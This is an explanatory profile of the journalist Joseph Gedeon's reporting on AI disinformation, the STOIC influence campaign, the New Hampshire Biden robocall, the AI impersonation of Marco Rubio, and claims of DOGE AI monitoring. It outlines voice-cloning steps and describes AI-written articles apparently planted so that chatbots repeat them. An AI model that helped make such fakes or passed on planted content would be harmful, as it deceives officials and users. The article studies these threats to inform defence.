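# Joseph Gedeon's reporting on AI security and the politics of AI

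## Gedeon's career and the record of his work

Joseph Gedeon is a journalist who has covered misinformation, criminal justice, national security and US politics. He wrote Morning Cybersecurity, Politico's newsletter on cybersecurity policy and politics, and later reported from Washington for the Guardian. He came to AI through the subjects he already covered. He reported on online falsehoods for the Associated Press (AP) around the 2018 US midterm elections, when generative AI played little part in them. By 2024 he was a national security reporter covering campaigns that used AI to spread falsehoods. He is mostly interested in what governments and impostors do with the technology, and much less in how the models work.

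PEN America, a free-expression group, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, published biographies of Gedeon while he was at Politico. Both call him a national security reporter, and neither calls him a technology reporter.

### From the Middle East to Washington

Gedeon began his career in the Middle East, then reported from Canada, the United Nations and across the United States, according to CEPA's undated biography, *Joseph Gedeon*, which also notes that he speaks English, French and Arabic. PEN America mentions Dubai and Montreal. An unofficial copy of a Gothamist staff page, *Joseph Gedeon*, adds that he wrote features and general news for Gulf News in Dubai. Only this copy names the newspaper, so that detail is probable rather than established. None of these biographies gives dates for his early career.

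Gedeon told PEN America that he was at the AP in 2018 and 2019, the first dates in the record of his career. He covered politics, misinformation, and race and ethnicity there. He says part of his job was to track how far false posts spread around big events and see which ones stuck. Russia was already one of the state actors involved. His later remarks about AI are largely comparisons with what he saw in those two years.

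By November 2019 he was working for WNYC, the New York public radio station that also owns the local news site Gothamist. The earliest item in *Joseph Gedeon*, WNYC's list of his credits, dates from 7 November and is about commissioners in Citrus County, Florida, who had rejected a library's request to renew its New York Times subscription. One of them had called the paper "fake news". Segments on Israeli politics and on the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi followed within weeks. The list has a gap between June 2020 and May 2021.

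After the gap, his credits look like those of a local reporter covering mostly criminal justice. In July 2021 he followed the fight over a judicial inquiry into the death of Eric Garner, who died at the hands of New York police officers in 2014. That September he worked on coverage of the 50th anniversary of the Attica prison uprising. The same month, WNYC ran his instalment of a series on the New York police after 9/11, about how the force infiltrated a Muslim charity and how that affected one man's life. On this evidence, he was covering surveillance before he covered AI.

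Between 26 October 2021 and 21 January 2022 the list changes to national segments, 39 in all, on subjects including the pandemic, the Supreme Court, Haiti and the nursing shortage. They often appeared several times a week. They were almost certainly made for *The Takeaway*, a national radio programme, since the episode notes for WNYC Studios' *North America has a Nuclear Waste Problem* (2023) describe Gedeon as a former producer there. Three of the segments concern technology or disinformation. One was about political disinformation in Spanish ahead of the 2022 midterms. Another, according to WNYC's summary, covered an Israeli military programme that used facial recognition to match photographs of Palestinians against a database of thousands of images. The third, which WNYC listed in January 2022, dealt with the antitrust case against Facebook.

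The facial recognition segment, from 16 November 2021, is the earliest of his listed credits that is clearly about a use of AI. But WNYC does not state what he did on each segment, and producers usually find guests and prepare a conversation that someone else conducts. Three segments out of 39 are also too few to show a specialism.

He had moved to Politico by 5 April 2023, when he returned to *The Takeaway* to discuss a Canadian proposal to bury nuclear waste near the Great Lakes. Lawmakers in Michigan and other northern states wanted the Biden administration to oppose the plan. This is the earliest dated record of him at Politico, but it does not concern cybersecurity, and it is unclear when he took over the newsletter. He was its author by the time of the PEN America interview. The interview is undated, but it treats Kamala Harris's replacement of Joe Biden as the Democratic nominee as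 recent and the election as still to come, which places it between late July and early November 2024. His interviewer remarks that he had written a lot about the war in Gaza and mentions his coverage of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, so his beat evidently extended beyond hacking.

By the following spring, Dana Nickel was anchoring the newsletter, according to *Politico taps Nickel to cover cybersecurity*, a notice dated 13 March (Roush, 2025). The notice does not mention Gedeon, but it gives a rough latest date for the end of his run. It does not show when he joined the Guardian. After that, AI stories in Washington were often about the government itself, including the AI impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

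### Disinformation, influence operations and deepfakes

Gedeon covered misinformation at the AP. The word usually means false or misleading material, whatever the motive of the person passing it on. Disinformation is a narrower term for such material when someone spreads it on purpose, and a reporter usually can't see that intent. An operator who invents a claim is spreading disinformation, but someone who believes the claim and reposts it is not. The two words mostly appear side by side in the PEN America interview, which does no harm for many purposes, but the distinction matters when someone wants to say who is responsible.

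An influence operation is an organised, often covert, effort to shift opinion in a target population. States commonly run these operations or pay others to do so. According to Fortune (2024), operations around an election can include false or exaggerated claims about candidates and issues, and posts that suppress the vote by misinforming people about election procedures or intimidating them. Posts can intimidate voters without making a false claim. A fake account can also post an ordinary-sounding opinion that a few hundred other fake accounts then repeat. A fact-checker who examines only the claims will miss this deception, because it is about who is speaking and how many of them there are.

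A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing what they did not. The definition does not depend on the maker's intent, so it can include an obvious parody that is not disinformation. Disinformation does not require AI, since a real photograph with a false caption can qualify. A comment that a language model writes for a fake account is not a deepfake because it doesn't depict anybody. AI-written posts and comments get less attention than fake video, but they are a large part of what Gedeon has in mind when he talks about AI and disinformation.

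A cybersecurity reporter covers all of this partly because US officials treat it as one problem. Fortune reported that national security officials had named cyberattacks on election systems and divisive influence operations together as a critical threat to the 2024 election. Jen Easterly, then director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told the AP that a foreign adversary had no way to alter the overall results, after state and local authorities had invested heavily in securing the vote. But disinformation can be harder to quantify, according to the same AP article. Investigators can often find out whether an intruder got into a voter database, but it is much harder to determine whether ten thousand fake comments changed anyone's vote. That difficulty applies to Gedeon's claims about the effects of disinformation as much as to anyone else's.

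### Morning Cybersecurity as a format

Policy newsletters like Morning Cybersecurity are written for people whose work depends on the subject, such as officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and company security teams. The Washington Post described a rival newsletter as news and analysis for "the Washington leadership audience" in a hiring announcement carried by Talking Biz News' *Washington Post hires Starks for cybersecurity newsletter*. A writer with such readers can skip the explanation of what an agency does and start with who is fighting over its budget, whereas a general news story has to make sense to someone who has never heard of the agency.

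Newsletters and news stories also differ in form. A newsletter issue typically contains several short items, many of which link to existing material, such as a hearing, an agency notice or another outlet's scoop, where readers can find the evidence. A news story normally covers one event and has to support its main claim itself, with documents or people in a position to know. Its writer is also expected to seek comment from anyone accused in the story. These conventions have many exceptions. Newsletters do break news, and a short news story may do little more than summarise a press release.

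Readers can learn little about Gedeon's own views from the newsletter, and even less from his news stories. The newsletter leaves more room for a personal tone, and choosing five items out of fifty takes some judgment, but that judgment is about what subscribers need that morning. If an issue leads with a warning about AI-generated robocalls, it is probably because something happened with robocalls. An alarming sentence about AI in a news story usually reflects the view of the official or researcher being quoted. Nobody would conclude from Gedeon's radio appearance about the Great Lakes that he opposes burying nuclear waste there, and readers should be just as cautious about inferring his views on AI, a subject on which they tend to be keener to know which side a writer is on.

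Several people have written Politico's "Morning Cybersecurity" newsletter within ten years, sometimes two at once, so a quotation credited only to the newsletter could come from any of them. Tim Starks wrote it from 2015 to 2020, according to Talking Biz News. Politico then hired Sam Sabin to co-write it, as Talking Biz News reported in *Politico hires Morning Consult's Sabin to cover cybersecurity*. Sabin left for a competing newsletter in July 2022, according to Roush (2022) in *Axios hires Politico's Sabin to cover cybersecurity*.

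Editors also contributed to Gedeon's work. Shortly before the 2024 election, Politico made Rosie Perper its cybersecurity editor; she was previously a news editor for national security, global policy and newsletters (Roush, 2024, *Perper named cybersecurity editor at Politico*). It is unknown how much any editor changed Gedeon's copy, but he may not have been solely responsible for the wording of a given item or the decision to run it.

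### The evidence for his views

Gedeon has discussed AI at length in only one known interview, with PEN America. It is good evidence of what he thought in the second half of 2024, but PEN America edited it for length and clarity. The interview belongs to a series meant to help reporters handle disinformation, so many of the questions are about how journalists should do their jobs. Many also concern an election whose result was not yet known when he spoke. Even his confident statements in the interview are not equivalent to published findings, which he would have had to defend to an editor.

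Judgments of Gedeon's reporting here rest on independent pages that cite his stories, the documents behind those stories, and the interview, without the full text of his articles. An independent citation can establish that a story ran under his name and what another writer took its main point to be, but it is a poor guide to the story's tone or to how many qualifications appeared further down. Citations also favour scoops, since other outlets have little reason to cite routine stories, so relying on them will make his work look more dramatic than it was. The documents are better for checking whether a reported fact was right, though they can't show how he presented it.

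This record is enough to check particular claims against what later came out, but not to count how often he wrote about AI or trace changes in his views from year to year. Crediting him with individual stories also requires care, because in the interview he describes one investigation as something "we had exclusive reporting on", and "we" may mean the newsroom.

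## Gedeon on AI, disinformation and cyber threats in his Politico years

PEN America's interview with Gedeon appeared on 13 September 2024, according to its listing of the series, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. Gedeon mainly argued that the misinformation he tracked in 2018 looked "amateurish" next to what he was seeing now. In 2018 people talked about bot farms, large sets of fake accounts run by a few operators. By 2024, he said, the bot farms were "very heavily AI", with machine-written messages on every big social media platform. He said disinformation campaigns still clustered around big events, but there was now also "a constant barrage" that mixed true and false claims to cause confusion. He named Russia, China, Iran, sometimes North Korea and, in the past year, Israel as the states responsible. Although he wrote a cybersecurity newsletter, he did not discuss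 the use of AI in hacking or network defence.

Gedeon also said that Russia and China were both investing over $1 billion in their disinformation networks. He gave no source or time period, and he did not explain what the money pays for. The last omission matters because a total that included state broadcasters, which operate openly, could pass $1 billion fairly easily, but spending that much on covert accounts alone would be astonishing. The Israel-linked campaign he described next reportedly cost $2 million, so $1 billion would pay for 500 of them. Without a source, the figure is weak evidence, and even a well-sourced budget would show little about whether the campaigns worked.

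### The campaign aimed at Congress

Gedeon said Politico had "exclusive reporting" on an operation with links to Israel's government that targeted over 120 members of Congress. The operation used hundreds of fake profiles to post thousands of comments a week backing Israel's military actions in Gaza and dismissing claims of human rights abuses.

His numbers hold up fairly well. Dier (2024), in *Israel Targets 128 US Lawmakers With Trolls*, a summary for the news site Newser, credits Politico with a count of at least 128 lawmakers, though without naming a reporter. Politico took the count from FakeReporter, an Israeli watchdog group. In FakeReporter's *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024), researchers list 449 fake accounts on X and 56,153 posts between 1 November 2023 and 6 March 2024. That is about 3,100 posts a week. But the total includes accounts that mostly advertised other things,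 such as a Thai gambling game, and only occasionally shared or answered the network's messages. The core group on X had 338 accounts. The researchers also found a little over 140 profiles on Facebook and suspected that there were many more. They were probably right, since Meta later removed over five hundred Facebook accounts, according to DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024). (DFRLab is the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online influence operations.)

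The targeting was narrower than "over 120 members of Congress" suggests. According to FakeReporter, 85% of the politicians targeted on X were Democrats, and 90% of the Democrats the accounts tagged were Black. On Facebook, most of the comments were on posts by just 45 politicians.

Meta and OpenAI both traced the accounts to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, but the link to the government comes from journalists. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC $2 million for the work, according to Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* (2024), an NPR story. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied it, and STOIC did not respond to NPR. The Times cited documents and officials involved in the effort, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel ran fake social media accounts to secure US Congress military funding*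 (2024). Gedeon's wording, that the government was "linked" to the campaign, seems about right.

Calling the whole of Politico's June story "exclusive" is a slight overstatement. Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher, had posted about the network in early February 2024. DFRLab's *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024) followed on 14 February and noted that most of the accounts were replying to US politicians. FakeReporter published on the network in March. Politico's new contribution was probably the count of lawmakers.

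"Disinformation campaign" is also probably the wrong name for it. Benjakob (2024) wrote in the Haaretz report *Israeli influence operation targets US lawmakers on Hamas-UNRWA* that the campaign was "not pushing out disinformation". Instead, it artificially amplified existing claims that employees of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had taken part in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The operators copied most of the articles on their sham news sites from real outlets. The deception lay mainly in the fake identities, so "influence operation" fits better.

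The firmest evidence of how much the bot farms used AI is in OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), since OpenAI could see what the operators had asked its models to produce. The operators used the models to generate web articles and comments, and to invent people with biographies to fit a chosen age, gender and location. So Gedeon was right that bot farms were using AI, but "very heavily" is harder to support. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that none of the operations the company had disrupted, including Russian and Chinese ones, relied on AI-generated content alone. He described operators mixing AI text with human writing.

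The results were often sloppy. FakeReporter found the name Keisha Thompson on five accounts, each with a different username. Some profiles used stock photographs, one used a picture of the actress Lisa Edelstein, and some claimed a gender or ethnicity that did not match the photo. The sentence "I gotta reevaluate my opinions due to this new information" appeared in 118 posts, according to Dier. OpenAI saw accounts with the same face replying to the same post, and a comment about Qatar "buying up" America under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. A language model can reword a comment a hundred times for almost nothing, so the operators were not making good use of the tool. The campaign looks like amateur work with a higher output, so it does not fit Gedeon's contrast with 2018 very well.

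Gedeon said it was hard to know whether the campaign had any effect, though he found it "disquieting" that government propaganda might be mixed in with the comments he scrolls through. OpenAI found little if any engagement from outside the network. It put the operation in Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6. Category 2 here meant posts on several platforms with no evidence that outsiders had significantly amplified them. One of the campaign's YouTube channels had a single video with no views. The fake accounts gathered more than 40,000 followers, but many of those may have been bots, according to the Times investigation as carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

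OpenAI has an interest in finding that misuse of its products had little effect, and it acknowledged that earlier takedowns may have made its engagement figures incomplete. But independent researchers also found little engagement. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes more than fifty other accounts, which accused Qatar of sponsoring disorder on American campuses. Their two main hashtags drew 289 and 66 mentions over two months. Some of the accounts promoted websites that STOIC had created, though DFRLab could not prove that the networks were connected.

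However, engagement may be the wrong measure. FakeReporter concluded that the operators wanted legislators to think Americans widely supported Israel's actions. A comment with no likes could still do that if a congressional aide read it and mistook it for a real voter's view. None of these investigations measured whether that happened, so the campaign's effect on congressional offices is unknown, though it almost certainly failed to spread among the public.

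Gedeon was less careful about offline violence. After saying that its causes are hard to measure, he brought up the killing of a six-year-old Palestinian American boy. According to court documents, conservative radio shows had influenced the accused. Gedeon guessed that the shows "could very well have included disinformation", but the example has nothing to do with AI.

### "Both legit and overblown"

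Gedeon told PEN America that fears about disinformation, deepfakes and generative AI in the election were both valid and overblown. He thought they were valid because AI can personalise false material and aim it at particular groups or regions. It can also produce so much that fact-checkers fall behind, and a correction may come too late for people who have already seen the claim. He thought the fears were overblown because people increasingly know that deepfakes exist and their media literacy "has gone way up". He also said that technology companies were paying more attention and the government was writing rules.

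All of his reasons for calm are about defences. He does not mention that many campaigns never find an audience, even though Politico's own exclusive was a good example. He also gives no evidence that media literacy has risen. His two concrete examples are Taiwan's election, as a reason for worry, and the response to a fake Joe Biden phone call, as a reason for calm.

Gedeon cited Taiwan's January 2024 election as a case of disinformation "affecting elections". There is little doubt that China tried to influence the vote, but Chihhao Yu's research group in Taiwan found that about half of the misleading narratives it analysed beforehand were domestic and half came from China, according to an NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2023). Yu added that Taiwanese outlets sometimes spread such stories on their own, which makes the work of Chinese state actors harder to pinpoint. Lai Ching-te,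 the candidate Beijing most opposed, won the presidency, although his party lost its legislative majority.

None of this shows that disinformation changed the result. Showing that would require an estimate of how people would have voted without it, and a way to separate Chinese material from domestic material. Lai's win doesn't rule out an effect either, since he might have won by more without the campaign. Gedeon may only have meant that false stories made the election more confusing and forced people to spend time answering them, which is a much safer claim. Earlier in the interview, he had presented Taiwan as a success, where officials and journalists "worked together to soften the impact".

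The phone call went out in New Hampshire on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic primary. Gedeon remembered it as an AI robocall "saying the primary for New Hampshire was on a different day", but the message gave the correct day. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, includes the text of the message. The imitation of Biden's voice says "this coming Tuesday", then urges Democrats to save their vote for November because voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans. The message falsely implies that voting in the primary would use up their vote for November. News reports in January had already described the call as telling Democrats not to vote, so Gedeon probably misremembered it.

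The FCC's investigation is good evidence for the worried half of his answer because it shows how quickly and cheaply the call was made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The acquaintance, whom Kramer described as a street magician, used software from the company ElevenLabs and sent back two recordings by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. By 7:12 the next evening, a calling firm had placed 9,581 calls. Domestic actors like Kramer, with no state behind them, hardly feature in Gedeon's account.

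Gedeon was right that the FCC responded within a couple of weeks using a decades-old law. On 8 February it confirmed that the 1991 Telephone Consumer Protection Act's limits on "artificial or prerecorded" voices also cover AI-generated ones. But he offered this as an example of election-focused AI regulation, when the rule applies to phone calls of any kind. It does not cover cloned voices in online videos, such as the fake Kamala Harris clips he mentions Elon Musk sharing on X.

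Later that September, after the interview had appeared, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. Kramer had made the calls appear to come from a number associated with a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The FCC noted that a violation does not depend on the content of the call. Kramer could have broken the same law with a human impressionist. Existing law was enough to punish Kramer, but only after thousands of people had received the call.

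### How the two halves look in 2026

Leaked files have since made the fear of personalised targeting more concrete. In August 2025 an institute at Vanderbilt University published 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. They describe AI agents that automatically choose targets and write and distribute propaganda, according to an editorial in the Taipei Times (2026). The company's data included 23 million Taiwanese household registration records, roughly the whole population, and covered every sitting member of Congress and more than 4,000 other American political and public figures. A system with a file on each target could presumably avoid posting about Qatar under a story about music. The documents are evidence of what GoLaxy was building, but the editorial does not report that anyone changed their mind.

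The operations that platforms catch still look fairly familiar. In August 2026 Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that it linked to Iran, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators used AI, and some of the accounts posed as everyday Americans. The accounts attracted thousands of followers, fewer than the STOIC accounts had. Operations that get caught are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the most skilful operators are the least likely to be caught.

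Neither half of Gedeon's answer applies to a newer tactic. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a website that an American advertising firm runs with Israeli funding, published more than 100 articles in under a month, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. AI wrote the articles, which appear to be meant for chatbots that scan the internet and may repeat what they find to users. Politico spotted the site first, though nothing connects that story to Gedeon. His reasons for calm assume that people see a suspicious post and have learned to doubt it, but here they would see only a chatbot's answer. Views and likes wouldn't measure the effect either, since an article with no human readers could still influence what a chatbot tells people. It is not yet clear whether the site's articles have done so.

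### Advice to reporters

Much of Gedeon's interview with PEN America is practical advice, some of it from Taiwan. He said journalists there debunked false claims without repeating them verbatim, explained the motives and wider patterns behind a campaign, and used charts to show how it spread. He recommends this approach because even a mocking story can introduce a conspiracy theory to people who had never heard of it, or make it more familiar to those who had. Familiar claims tend to feel more credible, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

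This means that a story starts with the fact. A report on the New Hampshire call could begin with the fact that the primary is on Tuesday and that voting in it does not affect anyone's vote in November, then add that a fake recording of the president suggests otherwise. But a paraphrase has to be accurate, and Gedeon's own summary of that call warned about a false election date, which someone who had received the call would not have recognised. When people need to identify a particular fake, there is a strong case for quoting a few of its words.

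To check material after a big news event, he recommends a reverse-image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, and a search for the words in a video or post. Both work well on recycled material. He had seen pro-Hamas accounts pass off clips from the Syrian civil war as footage of Gaza, and FakeReporter traced photos on some of the fake profiles it identified to stock libraries. A text search might have caught the accounts that DFRLab found posting the same sentence about universities as "havens for learning".

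These methods are much less useful when AI makes something from scratch. A generated face has no original to find, and a model that rewords every comment leaves no repeated phrase. DFRLab's investigators looked instead for visual mistakes, such as a tie worn backwards and meaningless Arabic lettering on an elephant's headband, but image generators now make fewer of them. Better writing does less to hide patterns in the accounts themselves. FakeReporter found that 225 of the core accounts on X were created in September 2023, 85% of them on a single day. Two of the sham news sites had shared an internet address. A reporter on deadline usually can't assemble evidence like that, so Gedeon's simplest advice, "not get ahead of yourself", is more useful than it sounds.

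He also suggested that reporters win back readers' trust by explaining how they verified information and why they chose particular experts, and by admitting mistakes. He thought local outlets had an advantage because their communities already trust them more. He warned against making people who spread disinformation feel like fools, since "sometimes they have a point" and may raise something a reporter has missed.

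## Reporting on AI in Washington: a faked Marco Rubio, Trump's AI policy and federal data

In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to send a handful of senior officials messages that appeared to come from Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. This deception was much more private than the fakes Gedeon discussed with PEN America, which were mostly public posts, plus one phone message that went to thousands of voters. The Guardian covered the Rubio case that July. Unofficial copies of its story carry Gedeon's byline, so he probably wrote it, but no independent page appears to confirm this. The Washington Post reported the case first, according to *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, an AP report (Lee, 2025).

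### The messages

The main evidence is a diplomatic cable that the State Department sent to all US embassies and consulates on 3 July. Bloomberg Law's *Rubio Impostor Used AI, Signal to Contact Foreign Officials* (2025) reports that, according to the cable, an unknown person created a fake Rubio account on the encrypted messaging app Signal in mid-June. The Week's *AI scammer fakes Rubio messages to top officials* gives the account's display name as marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, whom the cable did not name. They included three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, whom Lee describes as a senator.

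Some press accounts overstated the impostor's activity. Bloomberg Law reported that the impostor left voice and text messages for at least five people, and the headline of ASIS International's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice* mentions "calls to officials". But the passage of the cable quoted in The New York Sun's *AI Voice Deepfake of Marco Rubio Targets Foreign Diplomats and U.S. Politicians* describes Signal voicemails for "at least two" of the targets and one text message inviting a target to talk on Signal. It does not mention a live conversation. A voicemail is much easier to fake than a conversation because the impostor can throw away bad takes and never has to answer a question.

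The department thought the impostor was probably after information or access to accounts. The case looks more like phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy to get secrets or passwords, than an influence operation. Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called it "the new frontier for influence operations" in an interview for Goldman's (2025) *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI*, but a few private messages can't shift opinion in a population. A better example of disinformation is a deepfake video from that spring, in which Rubio appeared to say he wanted to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink internet service. Ukraine's government rebutted it, according to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials*.

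The attempt probably failed. An unnamed US official told the AP that the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", and Goldman found no public evidence that they had fooled anyone. The official had some incentive to play the matter down, and a foreign minister who had replied with something sensitive would have good reason to keep quiet. The five targets are also only the ones the department knew about. Still, the department most likely learned of the messages because recipients became suspicious and reported them, which fits the official's account.

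Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace disagreed, telling Goldman that the attempt failed because it "missed the right moment of human vulnerability", such as when a target is busy or under pressure, not because it was badly made. Timing may well explain why people fall for such frauds in general. But Cunningham did not say she had heard the recordings, and her employer sells protection against such attacks, so the official's judgment deserves more weight.

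Nobody seems to have publicly identified the culprit. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Rubio on 14 July asking who was suspected. In the letter, published by House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025), he acknowledged that he had no information that a foreign state was involved, though four of his six questions mentioned China. AI Incident Database's *Signal*, a page recent enough to list an incident from November 2026, still attributes the impersonation to "unknown actors". The database relies largely on news reports and could miss an attribution that officials kept secret, but it would probably have included a public accusation against a named person or state.

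The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that someone had also impersonated Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, when contacting elected officials and business executives. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, and some recipients heard a voice like hers that may have been AI-generated. That spring the FBI warned about a campaign of texts and AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior officials. No public information connects either with the Rubio messages.

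Most deepfake fraud has a more ordinary aim. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted 580 deepfake incidents in the first half of 2025, against 150 in all of 2024, according to Goldman. The most common scheme used fake public figures to promote fraudulent investments. These counts depend on what people report, so greater attention may explain some of the rise, but it probably doesn't explain all of a nearly fourfold increase in half the time.

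### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning uses AI and a recording of a person's voice to generate speech that sounds like them. The software the Rubio impostor used isn't publicly known, but commercial services all work in roughly the same way.

The user starts with a clean recording. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forensics, said 15 to 20 seconds of audio is needed, and Goldman gives 15 to 30. *GenAI Against Humanity* (2023), an earlier survey of AI misuse, puts it at a few seconds. Better samples tend to give better copies, and hours of a secretary of state's speeches and interviews are online. The user then uploads the recording to a service such as ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. The service may ask the user to confirm that they have permission to copy the voice, but in Futurism's *Bad Signal*, Farid describes a button that anyone can click.

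The software typically reduces the recording to a list of numbers that capture features of the voice, such as its pitch, timbre and accent. The user types a script, and a model trained on the speech of many people uses those numbers to generate audio that sounds like the chosen speaker reading it. A short sample is enough because the model has already learned how people pronounce English, so the recording only has to supply what is distinctive about Rubio's voice.

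Cloning can imitate Rubio's voice, but the impostor still needed something that Rubio might plausibly say to a foreign minister and a way to reach that minister. AI can also help with the script, and the cable mentions AI-generated text as well as voice. A live conversation is harder to fake because the impostor has to respond within a second or two to whatever the other person says. The Washington Examiner's *Marco Rubio deepfake scam underscores the ‘explosion’ of AI voice impersonation* mentions a 2024 attempt in which a deepfake caller posing as a senior Ukrainian official sought sensitive election information from Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

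Listening carefully is a poor defence against faked voices. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the AP that fakes had obvious flaws only a few years earlier, including inhuman voices, but that their makers now had the advantage over those trying to detect them. A short voicemail also gives a listener very little evidence to judge by.

### Why Signal suited the fraud, and which checks defeat it

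Signal's encryption stops outsiders from reading messages in transit, but it does not establish who opened an account. Users can choose any display name, so the State Department address on the fake account did not prove who was using it. Two people can confirm that they are connected to each other by comparing a security code in person or through another channel they trust, but someone who gets a first message from a new account has usually not done this.

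The fraud was also plausible because officials do use Signal. In March 2025 Michael Waltz, then Trump's national security adviser, accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group discussing an attack in Yemen. An account related to Rubio was in the same group, according to Futurism. The embarrassment reduced the app's use for national security group meetings, but individual officials kept using it for personal and professional messages, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

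The messages also bypassed the State Department's own computers, so the cable could describe "no direct cyber threat to the department" and still warn that outsiders might expose information. The department's security staff can't filter a message from a stranger's phone to a foreign minister's, so they can only tell people to expect it. The cable urged diplomats to warn their outside contacts about fake accounts.

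A minister's office that receives an unexpected voicemail from Rubio can call the State Department on a number it already has and ask whether he sent it. This is probably the simplest and most reliable check. It works however good the clone is, because the impostor does not control that phone line. Calling back the number that left the message would be useless. Siskind advises senior officials to avoid popular encrypted apps and stick to secure channels. That would help too, since any Signal message from Rubio would then look suspicious, but it depends on officials giving up the app, and many still had not after the Yemen episode.

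Technical defences cover only part of the problem. Aviad Mizrachi of the software company Frontegg recommended passkeys, login credentials held on a phone or a hardware key. A passkey works only with the genuine website, and a victim can't be talked into reading it out like a password. That should stop many attempts to take over an account, but it wouldn't protect a minister who answers an impostor's question about a negotiation. Krishnamoorthi asked whether the department planned to adopt content authentication, which would let recipients verify that a message came from it. Recipients, including foreign governments, would have to learn to use such a system and distrust any message without the proof.

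### DOGE and the monitoring of federal workers

No independent page appears to credit Gedeon with a story on Trump's AI policy, including the 2025 AI Action Plan and the attempt to bar state AI laws. There is much better evidence that he worked on a story about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then led in practice. *What A Day*, a newsletter from the progressive media company Crooked Media, names Gedeon as its writer's partner on an investigation for Crooked Media and the Guardian. The story, published on 10 April 2025, three months before the Rubio case, was about suspected AI use by the government itself.

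The two reporters spoke to more than two dozen federal employees at six agencies. An employee at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said managers had warned staff that DOGE was using AI to scan agency communications for statements against Musk, DOGE or Trump. The reporters also saw a warning that a manager at the Association of Clean Water Administrators had emailed to staff. The association represents state and interstate water regulators, which work with the EPA. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the email warned that all EPA phones, virtual meetings and calendar entries were "being transcribed/monitored" and that the results went into an AI tool. The manager did not know whether DOGE or the EPA was doing the analysis.

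Such a system could have been built with the technology available in 2025. Speech-recognition software can transcribe recorded meetings, and a language model can search the transcripts and chat messages for criticism of a named person, including sarcasm that a keyword search would miss. But recording every phone at an agency, including mobiles, is much harder than searching its chat messages, so the monitoring described in the email is less likely than a narrower version.

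Reuters had described the narrower version two days earlier. Its two main sources, both unnamed, were relaying what Trump appointees at the EPA had told managers about AI monitoring of apps such as Microsoft Teams. Fortune's *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (2025) said Reuters had reported that the technology was already in use at the agency, but Common Dreams points out that Reuters could not independently confirm this.

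The second story may not independently confirm the first, because Reuters published on a Tuesday and the EPA managers gave their warning at a meeting on Wednesday morning. The managers may have had their own information from their superiors, or they may have read Reuters. The water administrators' email could be independent evidence, but its author wrote only that "we recently learned" of the monitoring, without naming a source. Neither Crooked Media nor Common Dreams mentions a contract, a screenshot or a witness who had used the tool.

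The government's denials don't settle the matter either. The EPA called the story "fake news" and said it was "not monitoring or transcribing phone calls, meetings, or calendar entries". That covers almost every item in the email, but it leaves out chat messages, which Reuters' sources had described, and does not mention AI. The agency had told Reuters it was looking at AI to make its administration more efficient and was not using it for personnel decisions "in concert with DOGE". An agency could scan its employees' messages without contradicting either statement. The White House said none of the story was true, which is hard to reconcile with emails the reporters had read, unless it meant only that the warnings in them were mistaken.

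The investigation is therefore strong evidence that managers warned their staff about AI monitoring, but fairly weak evidence that the monitoring took place. In its own summary, Crooked Media wrote only that managers had warned staff that their communications "may be secretly monitored".

Other uses of AI in the government at the time make the EPA claim more believable. Larkin (2025) reports in *100 Days of DOGE* that the Army confirmed to Wired that it was using a tool called CamoGPT, reportedly to search its records for references to diversity programmes. Searching documents for disfavoured language is technically similar to searching conversations for it, although spying on employees is a much more serious step. Larkin also writes that three sources told NBC a language model was assessing the emails in which federal workers had to list five accomplishments from their week, though Musk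 denied this. None of these reports is known to be Gedeon's.

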